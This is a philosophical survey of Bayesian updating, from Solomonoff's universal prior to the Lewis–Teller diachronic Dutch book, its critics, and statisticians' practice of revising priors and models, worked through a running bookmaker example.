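ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

Here x is any finite record of outcomes. The weights are all positive and sum to 1, which is possible because one can number all the programs. Suppose the function certain of strict alternation has a weight of one millionth. If the coin alternates, the agent's credence in the record so far never falls below one millionth, because that term alone contributes as much. Her credence in the record is the product of her successive credences in each outcome. Twenty credences of 1/2 or less would bring it below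 one millionth, so she can give the actual next outcome a credence that low at most 19 times in the endless series. The same reasoning applies to every other computable pattern, with a limit that depends on the pattern's weight.

This prior meets Putnam's first condition, so by his argument it cannot meet the second. Solomonoff noted that it is not computable. No program can list all the computable probability functions and nothing else, because some candidates never produce a value and there is no general way to tell which.

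Around 1970, Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, gave a precise mathematical form to another of Solomonoff's proposals. He allowed candidates that get stuck, which produced a larger class that a program can list. The functions in this class need only be semi-computable, which means that a program can produce better and better estimates of their values that never exceed the values themselves. A weighted average of the whole class is also semi-computable, so it belongs to the class and therefore seems to avoid Putnam's argument.

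Sterkenburg argues that it does not, because the agent needs credences in the next outcome. Each of these is the value for the record with that outcome added, divided by the value for the record alone. Being able to estimate both values from below does not make it possible to estimate their ratio from below. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter first proved in 2015 that the ratios are not semi-computable, and Sterkenburg has a simpler proof.

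Suppose a program could estimate the ratios from below. It could then write a sequence of 1s while repeatedly estimating the agent's credence that another 1 will follow. An endless series of 1s is a computable pattern, so she must eventually detect it, and at some point an estimate will exceed 1/2. The program would then write a 0, resume with 1s until an estimate exceeds 1/2 again, write another 0, and continue forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet infinitely often the agent would have a credence above 1/2 in a 1 and see a 0. That contradicts her ability to detect every computable pattern. The most a program can do is produce estimates that eventually settle on the right credence, with no indication of how close they are at any stage.

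An agent who wants to bet before the next toss must stop calculating at some point. If she follows a computable rule for when to stop, her actual credences are computable and Putnam's argument applies to them. If she doesn't, no program can carry out her method, and it helps little that programs can approximate the prior it uses.

Levin's functions also break the laws of probability. Because a candidate may get stuck, the credences in heads and tails on the next toss can sum to less than 1, which exposes the agent to a Dutch book. She could avoid this by treating the shortfall as her credence that the series will end. Sterkenburg finds that interpretation awkward, since one could have included the end of the series among the outcomes to be predicted. Solomonoff rescaled the credences to sum to 1, but the resulting function is no longer even semi-computable.

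One could drop Putnam's second condition and treat the universal prior as an ideal for an agent with unlimited powers of calculation. Sterkenburg replies that Solomonoff's simpler average would then do just as well, and it obeys the laws of probability. The ideal agent would still assume that the process she observes is computable, though natural processes may not be.

She would also have more than one universal prior to choose from. Levin's construction gives more weight to sequences that a short program can generate, so some people see it as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple hypotheses. An objective measure of simplicity might determine the initial opinion that de Finetti left to the individual, but program length depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg points out that, for a given sequence, changing the language can alter the ratio between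 two universal priors by any amount. Sterkenburg had already rejected the supposed justification of Occam's razor in *Universal prediction* (2018). One can also define the same class of priors as weighted averages, without mentioning program length, and they detect computable patterns because they give every candidate some weight.

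## The bookmaker who changes the odds, 1967 to 1973

An agent who decides that her prior was poor may want to replace it instead of conditionalizing on it. Suppose the bookmaker does this. In the morning she posts 45 cents for a $1 ticket on the horse, 50 cents for one on a wet track, and 30 cents for one that pays only if the horse wins on a wet track. At noon she sees that the track is wet. She takes down the morning list, though she will still pay out on every ticket she has sold, and reconsiders the race. In the afternoon she posts a new list, on which a ticket on the horse does not cost the 60 cents that conditionalizing on the morning list would give.

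*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* (Howson 1993) credits Ian Hacking with first pointing out that the usual betting arguments do not forbid this.

### Hacking's dynamic assumption

Hacking pointed out in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) that the betting arguments then in print, including de Finetti's, dealt only with prices offered at one time. To describe learning as conditionalization, a subjectivist must also assume that once the bookmaker has learned E and nothing else, her price for an ordinary bet on a horse will equal her earlier price for a bet on the same horse that would be called off if E were false. Hacking called this the dynamic assumption.

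In his example, the bookmaker learns E and then gives the combination of H and E some extra weight, s, before she rescales her credences to sum to 1. Her new price for H is

(P(H and E) + s) / (P(E) + s).

With s = 0.1, the entry for a win in the wet column of her table rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and the entry for a loss stays at 0.20. Dividing each by the new total, 0.60, gives 0.667 for a win and 0.333 for a loss, whereas conditionalization would have given 0.60 and 0.40.

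Neither of her lists allows a static Dutch book, and an opponent who trades at both times has to guess which way her price will move. Suppose that in the morning he sells her the equivalent of a called-off ticket for 60 cents, hoping to buy back a ticket on the horse for less if the track is wet. If the track is wet and she posts 67 cents, he loses 7 cents closing his position. He would have made 7 cents by betting the other way, but he could not have known that in the morning.

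### The argument of Lewis and Teller

The American philosopher David Lewis answered this in a 1972 course handout. *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis 1999) explains that he had thought the argument was well known but could not find it in print and had to reconstruct it. The closest he found was Putnam's 1967 remark that someone who follows a certain learning rule can make coherent bets at every moment and still have an incoherent betting strategy over time. Lewis gave the handout to Paul Teller. *Conditionalization and observation* (Teller 1973) presented the argument and credited it entirely to Lewis, who did not publish his own version until 1999.

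Lewis changed one thing in the story, which is that the opponent now knows how the bookmaker will respond to the news. Say she announces in the morning that if the track is wet, she will post 40 cents on the horse. The opponent then sells her three tickets at her own morning prices:

- $1 if the horse wins on a wet track, for 30 cents;
- 60 cents if the track is dry, for 30 cents;
- 20 cents if the track is wet, for 10 cents.

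If the track is wet, he returns in the afternoon and pays her 40 cents for a $1 ticket on the horse. If it is dry, he does nothing more. These are her gains and losses in dollars:

| | Wet, horse wins | Wet, horse loses | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays for the three tickets | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Ticket on a win on a wet track | +1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket on a dry track | 0 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Ticket on a wet track | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
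| She sells a ticket on the horse | +0.40 | +0.40 | – |
| She pays out on that ticket | −1.00 | 0 | – |
| **Total** | **−0.10** | **−0.10** | **−0.10** |

The first two tickets together amount to a called-off ticket on the horse, for which she pays 60 cents. If the track is wet, she has in effect bought a ticket for 60 cents and sold it for 40. If it is dry, she gets her 60 cents back. Lewis's handout used only these two tickets, so its bookmaker loses 20 cents on a wet track and breaks even on a dry one. He thought that was bad enough, since she risks a loss with no chance of gain. Adding the ticket on a wet track, which is fair by her own credences, makes her loss the same whether the track is wet or dry.

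In general, if the price she will post differs from P(H|E) by y, the extra ticket pays y if E is true, and she loses yP(E) whatever happens. Here she loses 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) gives the same formula.

The method also works against Hacking's bookmaker if she announces her 66.7 cents in advance. The opponent buys the first two tickets from her in the morning and sells her a ticket on the horse in the afternoon. He still sells her the extra ticket on a wet track, which this time pays 6.7 cents. She loses about 3.3 cents in every case. A bookmaker who announces that she will stay at 45 cents whatever the weather loses more, 7.5 cents, because her afternoon price on a wet track is 15 cents too low.

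### What the opponent has to know

Lewis required the pieces of evidence to form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true. Each must fully describe a course of experience the bookmaker might have before the afternoon. The simple story has two, seeing a wet track and seeing a dry one, and she sees a wet track exactly when the track is wet. If it could be wet without her noticing, the opponent could not rely on her afternoon price.

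Without the requirement of full detail, the argument would imply that some people who update correctly are irrational. Suppose she will also see the horse walk round the ring, and she divides her credence of 0.50 in a wet track equally between a sound horse and a lame one. Her credence in a win on a wet track is 0.80 if the horse is sound and 0.40 if it is lame, so her credence given only a wet track is still 0.60. But if the track is wet, she will post 80 or 40 cents after seeing the horse, never 60, and either price will result from conditionalizing on everything she saw. An opponent who treats "the track is wet" as her whole evidence cannot exploit the difference, because he does not know in advance which price she will post.

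The argument also cannot rely on evidence that only the opponent has. Suppose the bookmaker sees the track but not the horse, and rightly posts 60 cents when the track is wet, while her opponent has a friend in the stables who will tell him if the horse is lame. He can then sell her a ticket for 60 cents only when the horse is lame, in which case the ticket is worth 40 cents by her own morning credences. Lewis remarks that this does not show that she is irrational, because the opponent is better informed.

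The opponent needs to know only whether her new price will be above or below P(H|E), not the price itself. D. Kaplan, then a student at Princeton, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out to Lewis that the opponent must know this in advance, because it determines whether he should begin by selling or by buying. The called-off ticket costs 60 cents whatever she plans to do later, so if he knows she will go lower, he can sell it to her and be certain that he can buy it back for less if the track is wet.

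That is enough for Lewis's two-ticket version, in which she may lose and cannot gain. To make her lose in dry weather too, the opponent must know the minimum size of the change. If he knows that she will post at most 50 cents, he can also sell her, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents on a wet track. She then loses 5 cents if the track is dry and at least 5 if it is wet.

### Three ways to run the book

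Three bookmakers start the day with the same morning price list and the same view of the track. The first keeps to a price for each contingency, so she will post 60 cents on the horse if the track is wet and 30 cents if it is dry. The second has announced that she will post 40 cents if it is wet. The third has no rule and will look at the track, think, and post whatever prices then seem right.

Nobody can make a Dutch book against the bookmaker who keeps to her conditional prices. Skyrms argues that an opponent could achieve by trading in the morning alone anything he could achieve by trading with her at both times. Buying a ticket on the horse for 60 cents in the afternoon, if the track is wet, has the same result as buying the called-off ticket in the morning. A Dutch book spread over the day would therefore amount to a static one against her morning list, which is impossible because that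 list obeys the laws of probability. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, combines this result, which Skyrms first proved in 1987, with Lewis's. Together, the two results imply that conditionalization is the only update rule that avoids a sure loss for a finite partition in which every piece of evidence has positive credence.

The bookmaker with the announced rule loses 10 cents, as the table shows, but a predictable habit that she had never mentioned would expose her just as much. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes an agent who posts prices like a casino's sports desk, and it requires only that she and her opponent can both foresee which prices she will post after each thing she might learn. If a neurosurgeon secretly tampers with her brain, however, the loss does not count as sure, because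 nobody could have expected her to anticipate the tampering.

The bookmaker with no rule might also post 40 cents in the afternoon. If an opponent had sold her the three tickets that morning, she would then be 10 cents down, like her colleague. But the opponent would have been gambling, because if she had posted 70 cents instead, she could have sold him the ticket on the horse for 30 cents more and ended the day 20 cents ahead. No plan he could make in the morning guarantees him a profit, whether or not she should have had a plan of her own.

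Two bookmakers can post identical prices all day, and only the one whose afternoon price was foreseeable faces a sure loss. Skyrms therefore applies the word "coherent" to what he calls an epistemic strategy, the morning prices together with a rule for changing them. He thinks that people who look only at the two lists of prices, as Hacking did, will understandably doubt that coherence over time exists. Hacking was right about the lists, and his point still holds for anyone who has not adopted a strategy, because Lewis's result concerns strategies.

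### Declining the bets

Rescorla distinguishes the Dutch book theorem, a mathematical result, from the Dutch book argument, which concludes that a person exposed to such a loss is irrational. Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos attacked the argument in *Against Conditionalization* (1990), objecting that an agent who can see the whole series of bets can decline it. The bookmaker who plans to post 40 cents knows her plan as well as her opponent does. If she can work out that buying his three tickets will leave her 10 cents poorer, she can refuse to buy them.

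Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, uses a decision tree to make the objection precise. He objects to a closely related argument about the credences a person expects to have later. His example is a woman who is sure that she cannot drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that after ten drinks she would be certain that she could. She gives herself an even chance of having ten drinks tonight. An opponent offers her a bet now and, if she gets drunk, another later. Her gains and losses, in units of value, are as follows.

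| | Sober | Drunk, can drive safely | Drunk, cannot drive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet offered now | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Bet offered if she is drunk | – | +1 | −3 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** |

Considered alone, the first bet has an expected value of half a unit, because she is sure that she could not drive safely. The second will look like a certain win when she is drunk. But if she expects the second offer, she can see that accepting the first leads to a loss of one unit in every case, so she refuses it. Maher compares her to someone who thinks rain is as likely as not but refuses an even-money bet on it because she would pay tax on her winnings and could not deduct her losses. Neither person misrepresents her credences by refusing. Maher supports this with Savage's proverb "Look before you leap", which is a little awkward for a defense of a permanent belief function based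 on Savage's principle.

Skyrms replies that Maher assumes the opponent will go home if she refuses the first offer. Suppose instead that he comes back anyway. Our bookmaker declines the three tickets in the morning, the track turns out to be wet, and he offers her 40 cents for a ticket on the horse. She accepts, because that is now her price. By her morning credences, this trade loses her 60 cents with probability 0.30, when the track is wet and the horse wins, and gains her 40 cents with probability 0.20, when it is wet and the horse loses. Her expected loss is

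0.30 × 0.60 − 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.10,

or 10 cents, the same as the loss she was trying to avoid. If the opponent pays her a tiny premium on every transaction, she will even prefer the certain loss, because it involves more transactions.

He also has a reason to return. If he began the day with her credences and conditionalized, he now thinks a ticket worth 60 cents is on sale for 40.

This shows that knowing her afternoon prices in the morning does not protect her from losing money if she must trade at them. It does not show that she must expect a customer to come and exploit them. If she could close the stall after lunch, or knew that no such customers were about, her plan would cost her nothing. Even then, she could not regard her planned price as a good one by her morning credences, because she would be selling for 40 cents something that she values at 60 cents on the supposition of a wet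 track.

### One transaction, two values

Lewis thought that a person open to a Dutch book has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction", which is irrational whether or not the person risks losing money. On Skyrms's reading, Ramsey also did not think the danger of losing money was the point.

Suppose the bookmaker will pay 50 cents for a ticket on the horse if the track is wet, and will do nothing if it is dry. One can describe this as a called-off bet that she makes in the morning or as a plan to buy a plain ticket in the afternoon if the track is wet, and the payments are the same either way. As a called-off bet, it is a gain by her morning prices, because she would pay up to 60 cents for the called-off ticket. As a plan, it is a loss by the price she intends to post in the afternoon, because the ticket will then be worth 40 cents to her. For Lewis,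 valuing the same arrangement in both ways is the same kind of fault as pricing a pair of tickets at $105 when the pair is certain to pay $100.

Howson denies that it is the same kind of fault. Someone who believes a proposition today and its negation tomorrow has changed her mind, and she would be inconsistent only if she believed both at once. In the static Dutch book, the agent regards all the prices as fair at once, so the sure loss proves that she is mistaken about at least one of them. The bookmaker with the announced rule regards 60 cents as the fair conditional price now but expects to regard 40 cents as fair later. She would be foolish to let people trade at both prices, but Howson thinks this would not make her beliefs inconsistent. He credits the point to David Christensen, who made it in 1991.

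One could repair the argument by restricting it to a bookmaker who already accepts, in the morning, the price she plans to post. Howson replies that this restriction makes the argument trivial. The price she now accepts for a bet on the horse given a wet track is her conditional price, and de Finetti had already shown in 1937 what that price must be.

Howson argues that a reasonable person can be vulnerable to the Lewis–Teller bets. He describes someone who is certain of a proposition, A, but has grounds for thinking that a developing brain lesion may make her doubt it tomorrow. Let B be the proposition that tomorrow her credence in A will be 0.8. She is certain of A and gives B some positive credence, so her credence in A given B is 1. But if she learns tomorrow that B is true, her credence in A will by definition be 0.8. She can foresee this mismatch today, and an opponent can use it to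 make a diachronic Dutch book against her. Howson sees nothing wrong with her present opinions. To bring them into line with the rule, she would have to become less certain of A today because of an illness that has no bearing on whether A is true.

Lewis has some protection against this example. He addressed his advice to a "severely idealized, superhuman subject" who runs no risk of mistaking the evidence, and a lesion that produces unfounded doubts is not a way of responding to evidence. Howson does not extend his conclusion to every kind of evidence. The trouble in his example arises because B is about the person's own future credence. When the evidence concerns something like a wet track, he agrees that an ideal reasoner who has settled her conditional credences will keep to them. But he allows that an ordinary bookmaker who sees the wet track may well change her mind about what it indicates,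 since nobody can always foresee how they will react to new information, or how they should.

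## Whether a rational agent needs a plan for every contingency, 1974 to 1989

A bookmaker with no rule for changing her prices escapes Lewis and Teller's argument, because an opponent cannot predict what prices she will post. Lewis conceded this when Kaplan and Harman raised it. He replied that someone who cannot predict her own response to experience is also irrational, but in a different way from someone who puts two values on one bet.

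His case for conditionalization as a general duty depends on that answer. If a rational person can foresee how she will respond to every course of experience, she in effect has an update rule, and any rule other than conditionalization exposes her to a sure loss. But a Dutch book can't prove that she ought to have this foresight, because the bets work only against people whose responses are already foreseeable.

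Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, reports Lewis's reason. Practical limitations aside, a rational person who imagines the different courses her experience may take will also know what she would believe at the end of each. This argument has some force. If the bookmaker's afternoon price will follow from reasons she already has and what she sees, she could work it out in the morning, given unlimited time to think. Her own verdict would surprise her only if she had not finished thinking.

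But this assumes that her reasons and the evidence allow only one price. If they allow 50 cents as well as 60, she cannot work out in the morning which she will choose, however hard she thinks. She could choose in the morning, but Lewis needs to show that she must. The assumption that her morning opinions and the evidence together fix a single rational response is very close to what he set out to prove.

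### Kyburg's dilemma

In 1978 Kyburg posed a dilemma about whether the rationality of a person's beliefs depends on their history. If it does, the bookmaker's afternoon prices are rational only if she reached them properly from her morning prices, which are rational only if she reached them properly from last night's opinions, and so on back to a first prior that nobody can justify. If it doesn't, tomorrow's beliefs can come from any source, so she could take her prices from a horoscope as long as they were coherent.

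Lewis's argument does not justify the first prior. A bookmaker who takes her morning list of odds from a horoscope also avoids a sure loss by keeping to it all day.

Kyburg could solve this problem in a way that subjectivists cannot. As Levi describes Kyburg's theory, a person's credences derive from the frequencies she knows about, by rules that are the same for everybody. The rules therefore determine tomorrow's credences from what she knows tomorrow, whatever she believed before. A subjectivist who adopted this solution would have to give up the view that two rational people with the same knowledge may disagree.

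### A commitment that can change

In the account Levi developed in 1974 and 1980, an agent's confirmational commitment is the function that fixes her credences for each state of full belief. A bookmaker who keeps the same commitment conditionalizes when she learns that the track is wet. If she has adopted a different commitment by then, her credence that a horse will win might be 0.40 instead of the 0.60 that conditionalizing requires.

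A commitment also applies when an agent loses a belief. Suppose the bookmaker discovers that the water she took for rain came from a burst pipe, and is no longer certain that the track is wet. Under her commitment, her credence returns to 0.45. Conditionalization cannot undo her certainty, because a proposition with credence 1 keeps that credence whatever else she conditionalizes on. Levi complains in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* (2007) that a person whose only rule for change is conditionalization could never give up anything she had once fully believed.

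Carnap had described something similar to a commitment in his later work, but he treated it as a permanent disposition of a mature person. For Levi it is an undertaking that a person may not be disposed to fulfil. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, mentions poor memory, limited powers of calculation and emotional disturbance as reasons why people fail to fulfil their commitments. This distinction weakens Lewis's answer, because the bookmaker can know what she is now committed to believing if the track is wet without being able to predict what she will believe. She may get the arithmetic wrong, or she may find a good reason to revise the commitment.

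Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, uses "confirmational tenacity" for the demand that a person keep her commitment fixed, even though logic does not require everyone to share it and other people rationally hold different ones. Someone who believes, as Carnap sometimes hoped, that logic singles out one correct commitment could defend this demand, because there would be no other correct commitment to change to. Subjectivists cannot defend it this way, because they accept that two people can rationally start with different commitments, yet they require each to keep hers for ever. If the bookmaker could rationally have begun the day with her rival's commitment, it is hard to see why adopting it at noon must be irrational.

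The Dutch book does not supply the missing reason, since it applies only to a change that someone can foresee. Levi concludes that tenacity is untenable as a general duty, but he defends what he calls confirmational inertia, the view that a person needs no justification for keeping her present commitment until something calls it into doubt, and should not change it without a good reason. This is also a reply to Kyburg's dilemma. Because only changes require justification, the bookmaker need not trace her opinions back to a first prior, but she is also not free to adopt any opinions she likes tomorrow. The strength of this reply depends on what counts as a good reason.

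### Good reasons for changing a commitment

One of Levi's reasons is that people who disagree may want to inquire together. Suppose a second bookmaker has a credence of 0.40 in a win on a wet track, the first has 0.60, and they want to investigate how the horse runs in the wet. If each keeps her own commitment, each begins by assuming that the other is wrong. Levi would have them start from the beliefs they share and treat both credences, and everything between them, as permissible. They may then choose any option that has the highest expected value according to at least one permissible belief function. If the track is wet and someone offers them a $1 ticket on the horse for 50 cents, they may buy it or decline it. At 35 cents they should buy it, because every permissible credence makes the ticket worth at least 40 cents.

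Agents who have weakened their commitments may later need to strengthen them again. Suppose they consider two hypotheses, that a horse likes wet ground and that it does not, and treat every division of credence between the two as permissible. Some of these priors are so extreme that no record of races will shift them noticeably. An experiment would be useless, because whatever the results, some permissible functions would still favour one hypothesis and some the other.

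Levi's remedy uses a rule for rejecting hypotheses. An inquirer should reject a hypothesis h only if, for every permissible credence function Q,

Q(h) < qM(h).

M(h) measures the value of the information she would gain by rejecting h, scaled so that the values for all the hypotheses sum to 1. The number q, between 0 and 1, is higher the more willing she is to risk error. Before the experiment, she should keep only priors that would not already lead her to reject one of the hypotheses.

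Suppose the two bookmakers value both rejections equally, so that M is 1/2 for each, and set q at 0.4. They will reject a hypothesis when its credence falls below 0.2, so they keep the priors that give each hypothesis between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose also that a horse that likes wet ground wins 60% of its wet races and one that doesn't wins 20%. Each wet race the horse wins triples the odds that it likes wet ground. The least favourable prior gives odds of 1 to 4. After two straight wins the odds are 9 to 4, which leaves a credence of 0.31 that the horse doesn't like wet ground. After three wins the odds are 27 to 4 and that credence is 0.13, so the bookmakers can reject the hypothesis that the horse doesn't like wet ground.

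If the inquirers had set q at 1, only the prior that gives each hypothesis 1/2 would have remained. Statisticians have often defended such even priors on the principle that equal ignorance calls for equal credence. On Levi's account, this prior comes from the inquirers' decisions about what information they want and how much risk they will take to get it.

De Finetti could treat the other bookmaker's disagreement as more evidence, though Levi would again accuse him of begging the question. The reason for strengthening is harder to treat as evidence, because wanting to run a useful experiment has no bearing on whether the horse likes wet ground. One could therefore object that Levi lets people's interests influence their credences. Levi replies that inquirers can keep the resulting bias under critical control when they state those interests openly. He also admits that the extreme priors left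 in the set may make hypotheses too hard to reject, and he describes his proposals as fragments of an account still to be written.

### Betting on a condition and accepting it

Levi allows a person's commitment to change, but under any one commitment he requires her price for a called-off bet to match the price she would post once she accepted the condition. In 1980 Kyburg distinguished these two prices and denied that they must agree. The odds a bookmaker would offer once she accepts that the track is wet rest on a different body of knowledge from the one she has when she sells the called-off ticket.

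Levi uses a two-urn example to show how far apart they can be on Kyburg's theory. Urn C holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn D holds 10 black and 90 white. Someone draws a ball from one of them, and we know nothing about how he chose the urn. The ball counts as a winner if it is black and from C, or white and from D. In each urn, 90% of the balls are winners.

Suppose that before the draw we are offered a $1 ticket on urn C, with the bet called off unless the ball is black. The ticket's value depends on our credence that he chose C. If that credence is 0.5, the ticket is worth 90 cents, and if it is 0.1, the ticket is worth 50 cents. On Kyburg's theory our credence in C may be anything from 0 to 1, so the ticket has no definite price. Then we see that the ball is black. The ball is now a winner exactly when it came from C, and by Kyburg's rules our credence that it is a winner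 should be 0.9. We can therefore offer definite odds on C, although we had no definite price for the called-off bet before the draw.

Levi regards this as getting something for nothing, since a precise opinion appears where there was complete ignorance. But a Dutch book could not be made against Kyburg's agent if she announced her plan and otherwise posted only her price of 90 cents for a winner. Those are exactly the prices a person would post if she gave each urn a credence of 1/2 and conditionalized. An opponent could exploit her only by getting her to name a price for urn C before the draw, and she says she has none. Levi's objection to her rests instead on the principle that the two kinds of conditional price should agree.

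### Rationality without a rule

Van Fraassen accepts more of Lewis's argument than Levi or Kyburg does, but still rejects its conclusion. In his example, a man called Bayesian Peter tosses a die of unknown bias. The chance of an ace may be any multiple of 1/10 from 1/10 to 1, and Peter gives these ten hypotheses equal credence. If the first four tosses are all aces, conditionalization will raise his credence in a fifth ace from 0.55 to 0.87. A travelling preacher then persuades him to give extra credence to hypotheses that would explain the aces well, which would raise the figure to 0.90.

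Peter soon finds he disapproves of his new rule. He imagines having to announce a credence in a fifth ace, with a penalty equal to the square of the credence he gives to whatever fails to happen. By his present credences, his expected penalty after four aces is 0.1131 if he announces 0.87 and 0.1140 if he announces 0.90. The preacher returns and tells him to change his present conditional credences to match the rule. But Peter leaves his credences about the first five tosses as they were, and a friend uses Lewis's bets to win $71.72 from him whatever happens. If Peter had changed those credences too, the bonus for good explanations would have been part of a new prior, and he would have been conditionalizing again.

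The preacher's rule is a version of inference to the best explanation, which van Fraassen opposes, but his conclusion covers every rule for responding to evidence, where the evidence consists of propositions a person comes to accept. If she commits herself to such a rule, it must be conditionalization, or her commitment is self-defeating by her own standards. He then asks why she must commit herself to any rule. She can foresee all the courses that experience might take and still intend to make up her mind when the time comes, confident that she will do so rationally and creatively. Van Fraassen rejects the objection that anyone who expects to be rational must expect to follow a rule, because whether rationality requires a rule is the point in dispute.

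Van Fraassen calls his position voluntarism because it makes free choice a part of rational changes of opinion. He explains it with a contrast borrowed from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes between Prussian law, which forbade whatever it did not explicitly permit, and English law, which permitted whatever it did not explicitly forbid. He favors the English model for belief, calling rationality "only bridled irrationality" and holding that it is rational to believe anything that one is not rationally compelled to disbelieve. *Putting a Bridle on Irrationality* (2007), an appraisal of his epistemology, treats this preference for permission over obligation as a constant in his thought.

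Van Fraassen's agent will conditionalize most of the time. Now and then she will accept a new theory that goes well beyond her earlier opinions and the evidence, as people did with the theories of Darwin, Einstein and Bohr. Van Fraassen draws on the American philosopher William James, who held that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that how we balance these aims is partly up to us. He says his main argument for voluntarism is in an earlier paper, "Belief and the Will", which concerns Reflection, the principle that a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later.

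Voluntarism also makes Kyburg's first prior less troubling. Van Fraassen agrees with the sceptic that we have no independent justification for the opinions we inherit, but he denies that it is irrational to keep them. He thinks a person can live perfectly well by updating what she learned as a child.

### Whether voluntarism permits too much

Van Fraassen himself raises the obvious objection to voluntarism. In his example, Peter announces that he saw a flying saucer yesterday and therefore now believes in reincarnation. If we point out that the sighting hardly supports the belief, he can say that he first accepted the evidence and then embraced a bold new explanation of it. Voluntarism seems to give us no grounds for criticizing him.

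Van Fraassen answers that we can ask whether Peter was courageous, reckless or foolish, as we would if he had built a house or joined a revolution, but we can't say that he broke a law of logic. Van Fraassen concedes that this is "not very satisfactory" as a response to the danger of relativism, and adds two replies. First, opinions can fit the facts well or badly. If someone announces a probability of rain every morning, we can check whether it rains on 70% of the days when the figure is 70%. Second, a person need not abandon an opinion merely because she could rationally have arrived at a different one. Someone committed to ending poverty may know that she would not have cared with another upbringing, but that gives her no reason to care less.

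These replies leave a difficulty about the boundary between following a rule and making up one's mind. Suppose the bookmaker never adopted a rule, but notices from her old price lists that on wet days she always ends up 20 cents below her called-off price. Only her knowledge of herself has changed, yet she is now open to a sure loss if an opponent has noticed the pattern too. She can restore coherence by changing her morning prices or by resisting her afternoon habit. But if 60 cents this morning and 40 this afternoon was a reasonable pair of prices before she noticed the habit, it is odd that noticing it should make the pair unreasonable. Lewis could say that the fault was always there and she just didn't know it. Van Fraassen would have to say that a person is no longer free in the choices she can predict she will make.

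Kvanvig argues in *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology* that van Fraassen's case against rules other than conditionalization is unsound. He also argues that van Fraassen's voluntarism faces a fatal dilemma because ordinary reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that further information can undermine a previously reasonable conclusion.

Dormandy (2012), in *Rationality*, thinks that voluntarism gives people too much freedom and too little responsibility, and denies that updating is voluntary in the strong sense that voluntarism requires. But Dormandy agrees with van Fraassen that a rational person can undergo a scientific or religious conversion, and that picturing her as a machine that turns numbers into other numbers leaves this out. Dormandy therefore keeps conditionalization as the only rational response to evidence, but counts as evidence any experience that gives a person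 reason to change her mind, including one that surprises her.

On this view, a bookmaker who posts 40 cents on a wet track may have learned more than that the track is wet. She may also have responded to something that troubled her in how the horse picked up its feet. Her price could then still agree with conditionalization, but only if her morning credences already implied 0.40 for a win given a wet track and a horse that moved that way. She may never have imagined a horse moving that way until she saw it.

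## How statisticians revise priors and models, since 1980

After writing down a model and a prior, statisticians often get data unlike anything they expected. Many respond by discarding the posterior, changing the model or the prior, and analysing the same data again.

Suppose the bookmaker wants to know how much faster than usual a horse runs on wet ground. Her prior for its average gain in seconds, μ, is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, so she is about 95% sure that μ is between −2 and 2. She assumes that the gain on a single run varies around μ with variance 1. She times one run on a wet track, and the horse is 6 seconds faster than usual.

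With these assumptions, conditionalizing gives the prior mean and the observation equal weight. Her posterior for μ has mean (0 + 6)/2 = 3 and variance 0.5. She is about 95% sure that μ is between 1.6 and 4.4, a range that excludes both her earlier best guess and the result she recorded. The posterior variance would have been 0.5 whatever the result, so a gain of 0.6 seconds would have left her exactly as confident.

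A prior predictive check compares the result with what she expected before the run. The result is the sum of μ and the variation in a single run, so her prior distribution for it has mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. A gain of 6 seconds is 6/√2, or about 4.2, standard deviations from the mean. Her prior credence in a result at least that far from the mean, in either direction, was about 2 in 100,000. She may have seen a very rare event, but she may also have chosen too narrow a prior or started the stopwatch late.

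### Estimation and criticism

The statistician George Box built a theory of scientific method around such checks. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, described scientific learning as an alternation between estimation and criticism. Each uses one factor of the investigator's full model:

p(y, θ | A) = p(θ | y, A) × p(y | A).

Here y is the data, θ is the unknown quantity, and A is all her assumptions, including the prior. The factor p(θ | y, A) is the posterior, which she uses for estimation as long as she accepts A. The factor p(y | A) is the probability she gave the data in advance. If it is unusually low compared with the probabilities of other possible results, she has reason to doubt A.

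Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, gives an example with ten trials and a prior for the proportion of successes that has a mean of 0.2. If three trials succeed, the predictive probability of a result no more likely than that is 0.42, and the investigator can go on to the posterior. If eight succeed, the probability is 0.0013, and the posterior mean is 0.4, far from both the prior mean and the observed frequency of 0.8. An investigator who is practically certain that the proportion is 0.2, perhaps because she is spinning a five-sided top that looks well balanced, will still be practically certain after eight successes. She could detect the problem from the predictive check but not from her posterior.

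Box also explains why an investigator can't criticize models just by comparing their posterior probabilities. Suppose she considers three models, and their posterior probabilities are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. A fourth model that she has not thought of may be a thousand times more probable than the other three together. If she had included it, the third model's probability would have been about 0.001. Studying how the data depart from the third model might have shown her that it was wrong and suggested the fourth.

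Box's investigator conditionalizes while she accepts a set of assumptions, and may replace them if they fail a check. In Levi's terms, the failed check is her reason to change her confirmational commitment. An agent who may never revise her belief function can use only the estimation half of Box's method. After timing the horse, she must keep her estimate of 3 seconds until more data change it.

### Models that nobody believes

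Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, deny that this kind of revision is conditionalization. They favour posterior predictive checks, in which a statistician fits the model, simulates new data sets from it, and compares them with the real one.

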